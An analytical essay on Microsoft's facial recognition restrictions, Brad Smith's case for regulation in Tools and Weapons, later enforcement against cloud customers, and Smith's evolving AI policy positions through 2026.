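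Microsoft's decision not to sell facial recognition software to police had little immediate effect on its business. Smith said the company was not supplying the technology to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*. An internal committee decided which other sensitive sales to allow, using criteria that Microsoft would not publish.

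The pledge also didn't mention federal agencies, which mattered because the DEA emails came out the following week. BuzzFeed News asked whether Microsoft was supplying facial recognition to federal law enforcement and got no immediate answer. The ACLU complained that the company had refused to say whether it would sell the technology to agencies like the DEA.

Smith had now accepted part of the ACLU's 2018 demand, but he repeated his old argument against it. He said the country would be no better off if all the responsible companies left the market to those "not prepared to make a stand". The ACLU of Northern California welcomed the pledge, "as little and as late as it may be", and called on Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that would legitimize police use, one of which the ACLU had just helped defeat in California. Microsoft could refuse to sell without a law and also lobby for a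 law that would let it sell without contradicting itself, but the value of the pledge then depends on how strict a law Microsoft would accept.

### From principles to terms of service

Microsoft's later restrictions are much easier to check, because the company put them into the conditions that customers must accept. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, published by Microsoft, explains that from June 2022 new customers had to apply for access to facial recognition and say what they wanted it for. Existing customers had a year to obtain approval. Microsoft also began withdrawing software that claimed to infer people's emotions, age or gender from their faces, except in a few tools for people with disabilities. The withdrawal covered the kind of gender labeling that *Gender Shades* had tested.

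In 2024, Microsoft extended the police restrictions to its Azure OpenAI service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. The new terms banned facial recognition "by or for a police department in the United States", according to Techstrong.ai. They also banned police anywhere in the world from using live facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The California agency had asked Microsoft for almost exactly this use. Smith had refused because the software was biased, but the ban has no exception for improved software.

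Microsoft also began to require some of what it had previously only encouraged. By September 2024, its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* required customers to provide "meaningful human oversight". The broader code that Microsoft adopted in 2025 requires customers to give the notices and obtain the consents that the law demands. It still doesn't require either from a shop in a place with no such law, though the 2018 principle was supposed to encourage such customers to do both.

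The same code prohibits ongoing surveillance and live identification of a person without their "valid consent". Read literally, this is stricter than the law Smith had proposed, since it has no exception for a court order and a suspect is unlikely to consent to being followed. The *Transparency Note* is looser, advising customers to "avoid" ongoing surveillance and saying that police should be able to conduct it only in narrow circumstances and with adequate protections. It also notes that the face service doesn't work on large numbers of live camera streams, so Microsoft may not be giving up much business.

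The 2026 version of the note lists the uses for which a government may apply, including controlling entry to buildings, finding missing people, identifying crime victims and responding to life-threatening emergencies. Officials may also use the service to help prosecute or defend an adult suspect whom police have already caught, if the country has fair and independent courts.

For some police searches, Microsoft's current rules are stricter than any law it has called for. Its 2018 proposals would have let detectives run a robbery suspect's photograph through a mugshot database without a court order. Detectives can't use Microsoft's service for that search today, because the company bars state and local police from using it, and its list of approved government uses doesn't include an ordinary search for a suspect who is still at large.

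Microsoft's rules still leave a gap for federal agencies. The 2025 code bars use "by or for a state or local police department", but neither it nor the 2026 note lists federal law enforcement among those excluded, so a federal agency could apply for one of the approved uses. Microsoft vets applicants at its "sole discretion", and the published rules don't show which agencies it has approved.

### What customers do with rented computers

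These terms apply to Microsoft's own AI services. A customer who rents ordinary storage and computing power from Microsoft to run another company's facial recognition would seem not to be bound by most of them, though Microsoft's general rules on acceptable use would still apply. Smith identified this problem in July 2018 but did not resolve it. The biggest test since then concerned recordings of phone calls, so it can show how Microsoft enforces its rules on cloud customers but not whether the company kept its facial recognition principles.

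On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, which it had collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft (2025) had already reviewed the military's use of its technology and found no violation of its terms. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes that finding partly to "those who knew most" having "told the least". Microsoft then commissioned a second review from Covington & Burling, the firm that had audited AnyVision.

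This time Microsoft acted before the review ended. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. "Microsoft is not a government or a country", he wrote, adding that like every company it decides what to offer its customers. In 2018, by contrast, he had worried about unelected companies setting rules for governments.

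The investigators did not look at the military's data because Microsoft does not open customers' content in such inquiries. They worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and messages. This policy protects customers' privacy, but it also means that Microsoft may depend on leaks to learn that a customer is breaking its rules. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

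Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with the same factual findings. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promises to review national security contracts more closely before signing them and describes a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It still supplies the Israeli ministry with software, cloud computing and AI services, including translation. Microsoft also notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the disputed data to a competitor's cloud. If those reports are correct, Smith was right that a determined government can find another seller, though Microsoft still refused.

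Microsoft has not gone that far with ICE. The agency's data on Microsoft's servers grew from about 400 terabytes in July 2025 to almost 1,400 by January 2026, according to leaked files described in Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples*. ICE's budget and workforce also grew quickly in those months, which could account for some of the increase. The agency uses facial recognition, but the files don't show what it stores with Microsoft, so they are not evidence that Microsoft supplies or hosts that work. Microsoft was responding to reports about these files when it made the February 2026 statement that Singh reported, about what it did "not think" ICE was doing. The company may not be able to say anything firmer unless it is willing to look at a customer's data.

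## How does Tools and Weapons make the case for inviting regulation?

Penguin Press published *Tools and Weapons* in September 2019, fourteen months after Smith's July 2018 post. Smith and Browne, a senior communications director at Microsoft, give an insider's account of the company's dealings with governments over surveillance, privacy, cyberattacks, social media and artificial intelligence. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates wrote the foreword. Smith and Browne mainly argue that a company whose inventions transform society shares the duty of dealing with the consequences, and that governments have a duty to regulate faster.

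The facial recognition chapter applies both duties to one product, with Microsoft limiting its own sales while asking for a law. Smith evidently thought the July post applied more widely, since the book repeats the post's opening remark that even a broom can sweep a floor or hit someone over the head.

The publisher's page quotes the *Seattle Times*, which found the book's case "persuasive, pragmatic", but publishers select favorable quotes. Chuck Cosson's review in *Tool Without A Handle*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, is more useful (Cosson, 2019). Cosson had worked at Microsoft on its response to Chinese censorship and was sympathetic, but he compared the book to the ones political candidates publish, with a corporation as the candidate. He found a little too much "corporate communications polish", and complained that some of the remedies treat coming together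 to work on a problem as though that solved it. The complaint is less fair to the facial recognition chapter, because by then Smith had a list of rules to propose.

### The race to the bottom

Smith's main economic argument is based on the fact that facial recognition improves with data. A vendor that signs many customers early can learn from more faces, which makes its product more accurate and attracts more customers. A vendor that turns down risky deals loses revenue and falls behind. Customers who want the technology for bad purposes then buy it elsewhere, so the careful vendor has lost business without protecting anyone. Smith told the Brookings audience that he worried about less thoughtful companies causing "the market to tip". His remedy was a law setting minimum rules for every vendor.

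Suppose, with invented numbers, that two vendors can each bid for a $10 million contract that would put people's rights at risk. If both bid, they split the work and earn $5 million each, while a lone bidder earns the full $10 million. Each vendor makes more money by bidding, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that nobody took the contract. Now suppose a law fines any vendor that takes part $20 million. If the authorities catch half the violations, the expected fine is $10 million and bidding is no longer profitable. If they catch one in five, the expected fine is $4 million and both vendors still bid. The floor therefore needs enforcement, which was a weak point of the Washington law that Microsoft supported.

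The claim about data is weaker than the claim about revenue. A vendor learns from a customer's photographs only if the contract lets it keep and train on them. Legislators could stop this by forbidding companies to reuse face images for new purposes, but Microsoft had considered that limit and left it out of its proposals.

Elsewhere in the book, Smith and Browne take a more relaxed view of data. Cosson recounts that in their chapter on open data, they reassure smaller firms that data is non-rivalrous, meaning one company's use doesn't prevent another's, and that people everywhere create more of it. If that is right, a careful vendor should be able to catch up. Cosson was doubtful, since the book's success stories depend on enormous collections of data.

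The evidence from 2018 doesn't show a market about to tip. Microsoft had already refused some deals, yet it was at or near the top of NIST's rankings that November. But it had been selectively refusing deals for only a few months, and the rankings measure accuracy rather than sales.

Microsoft had also shown that one company can sometimes go further than the law requires without waiting for its rivals. When the European Union's privacy regulation took effect in May 2018, the company gave customers everywhere the European rights to see, correct, delete and move their data. By December, Smith said, 3 million Americans had used these rights, compared with 2 million people in the EU. But letting customers download their data costs a company much less than refusing to sell to a police force, so the race to the bottom is a danger mainly where restraint means giving up the sale.

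### The antitrust lesson

Microsoft had also learned from resisting regulation that a powerful company should compromise early in response to public concern, while it still has some goodwill. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued it in 1998 for abusing its monopoly in personal computer software, and in 2000 a judge ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court overturned that order the following year, and Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department. Disputes with European regulators and competitors went on for years. Smith became general counsel in 2002 and built his reputation by settling them.

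Cosson remembers the effect on the company's culture, writing that Microsoft in 2006 was more aware than its peers of the trouble that arrogance could cause a technology giant. Smith also drew a more technical lesson from Microsoft's experience of regulation in Brussels, which gave him the idea that a single state could open up facial recognition to independent testing for everyone.

The antitrust lesson is good advice for a company, but it is little help to the public in choosing which rules to adopt. A company that has learned to settle early will prefer moderate rules now to harsh ones later. Accepting moderate rules now may be sensible for everyone, or it may leave the public with less than it would have won by holding out.

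### Cars, food and informed buyers

Smith found a more public-spirited precedent in other industries. In the July post, Microsoft recalled that car makers spent decades resisting regulation that people now take for granted, such as rules on seat belts and air bags. Smith made much the same point about air safety, food and medicines. Customers trust these products partly because someone enforces standards, and that trust helps sales. He hoped the same would happen with facial recognition.

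The comparison is a persuasive answer to anyone who thinks regulation always ruins an industry, but it gives less support to the rules Microsoft wanted in 2018. A drug company has to convince a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft needs certification before it carries passengers. Microsoft proposed no comparable approval requirement for facial recognition, and at first it did not even want a minimum standard of accuracy. Governments also imposed car safety rules over the industry's objections, so those rules are better evidence for regulation than for waiting until an industry invites it.

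Smith had in mind something closer to the label on a packet of food. At Brookings he argued that markets work when buyers know what they are buying, and he praised *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests products, for helping to make cars safer. He wanted independent testing to do the same for facial recognition.

This should work well when the buyer suffers from the mistakes. A bank that lets customers withdraw cash by showing their faces will lose money if the software confuses two of them, so it has a strong reason to read the test results. But if a police department's software picks the wrong man, he goes to jail. The department may care about that, and a lawsuit may make it care more, but he had no say in which product it bought. Better information also can't protect a political demonstrator from a government that wants to identify everyone at a rally, because that government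 will use the test results to choose the system that identifies people best.

Smith partly recognized this, since he wanted human review and limits on surveillance as well as testing. The argument about informed buyers supports only the testing and documentation rules.

### Cutting off an agency

The chapter also responds to the employees who had wanted Microsoft to drop its contract with ICE. It repeats Smith's view that unelected companies should not police an elected government, and warns that withdrawing an agency's technology can hurt the people the protesters want to help.

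The book uses the border agency's records on migrant families as its example. When officials separated parents from their children, they overwrote the records linking each family, and the government later struggled to match children with their parents. Reuniting the families required working computer systems, so a supplier that suddenly shut off an agency's email and databases could have made the job harder.

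This is a strong argument against an abrupt and total shutdown, but the border agency lost those links while it had its technology, so continued supply did not guarantee good treatment. The argument is much weaker against refusing to sell something new. An agency that has never had facial recognition doesn't depend on it to find a child's parents, and a company can decline to provide it without cutting off the agency's email.

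A supplier has intermediate options even for existing services. It can give notice, help move the records elsewhere, or withdraw one service and keep the rest. Microsoft did something like the last in 2025, when it disabled certain services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry but kept supplying others.

### The regulatory capture objection

People often suspect that companies asking for regulation want mild rules to forestall strict ones. Economists and political scientists study this as part of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In their 2014 collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture more narrowly, as regulation that an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers away from the public interest and toward its own.

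By that definition, a critic alleging capture would have to show that the public got a worse law than it otherwise would have, and that Microsoft intended this. Showing that Microsoft expected to profit from the law would not be enough.

The ACLU of Washington came close to making the charge in December 2018, when it warned that notice and consent could become an "illusion of privacy protection" that helps face surveillance spread. A shop that posts a sign can tell angry customers that it has followed the law, even if the sign gave them no practical choice. Weak regulation may be worse than none, because it makes the practice look respectable and reduces the pressure on legislators.

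Cosson observes that the facial recognition chapter has the same features as Microsoft's 2006 testimony to Congress about censorship in China. In that testimony, Microsoft urged critics to remember the benefits of technology, left the hardest political questions to governments, and preferred principles agreed by consensus to "draconian legislation". Cosson approves of this approach, but his comparison unintentionally helps the critics. It could suggest to a less sympathetic reader that a company can welcome regulation in general for many years while objecting to most strict proposals.

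Microsoft's size also matters, because such a large company can cope with complicated rules more easily than a start-up can and has far more opportunities to influence them. When Smith spoke at Brookings, the moderator introduced him as the head of a team of more than 1,400 people working on business, legal and corporate affairs in 55 countries. The moderator also thanked Microsoft for its long-standing financial support of Brookings.

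The best reply to doubts about Microsoft's motives is that motives are hard to know, but anyone can read a specific proposal and judge it on its merits. Independent testing is a good idea even if it makes Microsoft look good. The rule that shoppers consent by walking past a sign is a bad rule, whoever suggests it.

That reply is correct but incomplete, because a proposal also changes what else a legislature is likely to pass. A legislator who feels she has to do something about facial recognition can vote for a moratorium if that is the only bill available. If Microsoft offers a milder bill, she can vote for that and consider the matter dealt with. To judge the company's influence, we would need to know what would have happened without it, and we can't learn that from reading the bill.

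Smith answered at Brookings that the first law need not be the last. Asked whether he was putting the cart before the horse, he said that others would probably want "a bigger cart" and that he would rather start with a few of reasonable size. This is reassuring only if a modest first law leaves legislators free to build on it.

### From facial recognition to AI as a whole

Smith and Browne treat facial recognition as a model for dealing with other kinds of AI. A company begins with general principles, such as those Microsoft had published for all its AI work earlier in 2018, and then tests them on concrete uses. A salesperson can learn little from a commitment to fairness until they have to apply it to a specific request, such as a police force asking for software that checks every driver its officers stop. By working through such cases, the company learns which problems it can solve by changing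 its own conduct and which need a law. It should pursue both kinds of solution at once.

This is a sensible way to learn, and much better than publishing principles and leaving them on a website. It suits facial recognition particularly well because the technology does one thing. Microsoft could list the main settings where people would use it, such as shops, airports and police investigations, and propose a rule for each.

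The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which may be used both to write software and to give medical advice. Its developer can't examine every use in advance, and some of the dangers come from what the model can do, whoever the customer is. Rules for individual uses will often come too late, so regulators may need to examine the model before anyone uses it. Microsoft moved in this direction in its later proposals.

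### Microsoft's requests since the book

In May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, and supported having a new government agency license the most capable models. In 2018 Smith had wanted vendors to disclose more about their products and let outsiders test them. Licensing is much closer to how medicines are regulated, because a developer has to get the government's approval first.

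Two years later, Smith's emphasis was very different in *Winning the AI Race* (2025), his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. He asked for faster permits for power lines, more worker training, more research funding and better access to government data, but not for a new AI safety law. He estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million electricians over the next decade. He also wanted the Trump administration to remove limits on the number of AI chips that American companies could export to countries such as Poland, India and Saudi Arabia, while keeping security standards for the data centers that would house them.

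The hearing was about American competitiveness, so we shouldn't read too much into the omission. The change in how Smith used the idea of a race is more striking. In 2018 he feared that early deals would give careless companies a lasting advantage, and he wanted rules to slow them down. In 2025 he told senators that the contest with China for foreign customers would probably go to "the fastest first mover", and he wanted the government to help American companies move faster. He was describing much the same kind of market both times. Smith could reply that he still favored security standards, and that losing customers to China would leave the United States with less influence over how they use AI. But a government that accepts his argument for helping companies move faster will find it harder to impose the kind of rules he wanted in 2018.

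By July 2026, Smith was again discussing regulation. According to Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, the Commerce Department had used export control law in June to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models, citing a cybersecurity risk. The government used export controls because it had no better tool. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another model. Smith thought the government was right to act on the danger it saw in Anthropic's case, and he agreed that the most advanced models need assessment before release. But he complained that companies faced "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and could not plan.

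He also worried that foreign customers would stop buying American technology if they could not count on continued access to it. This is the commercial side of the book's warning about cutting off agencies, since customers who fear losing access will look for another supplier, whether they expect to be cut off by the company or by its government.

Smith went further in a BBC interview that October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* that Smith said a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI, and that every carton of milk was subject to rules and inspection. He called for an emergency brake on AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, and for a law requiring companies to tell victims when AI agents break into their systems. He considered it most important that government evaluators approve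 frontier models, the most advanced ones, before release. He said voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough.

The milk comparison makes inspecting AI sound easier than it is. Milk inspectors know which bacteria to look for and how many are too many, but evaluators of a new AI model may not know what it can do, let alone agree on how much risk is acceptable. That is a reason to invest in testing, and Smith singled out Britain's AI Security Institute as the best in the world at it. Britain could publish test results that help other countries, but if it refused to approve a model, a company could still release it elsewhere unless other governments adopted the same rule.

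Smith still thinks, as he did in the July post, that voluntary restraint is no substitute for law, that governments should act before they have all the answers, and that regulation can make customers trust a product. The emergency brake also partly addresses the problem of rented computers, which he left open in 2018, because he wants it built into the cloud infrastructure as well as held by the companies that run the models. The biggest change is in when he wants the government to step in. He was content to let vendors sell facial recognition first and let testing and competition improve it, but he now wants an official check on the most advanced AI before it goes on sale.

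Microsoft's position on state laws is less clear. In 2018 Smith called states and cities "the incubators of new ideas" and expected them to act before Congress. In January 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, published guidance on when federal AI law should override state law. MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026) quotes its principle that once Congress sets a national approach to a specific issue, that approach should replace state laws on it. Microsoft may not agree with everything the group publishes, and it is reasonable to want to spare businesses fifty different sets of rules. The principle is also narrower than a general ban on state AI laws, since it leaves states free to act where Congress has not.

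It would still give a modest federal law a much larger effect. If Congress had passed Microsoft's 2018 proposals on those terms, Washington State could not have kept its stricter rule against scanning a crowd.
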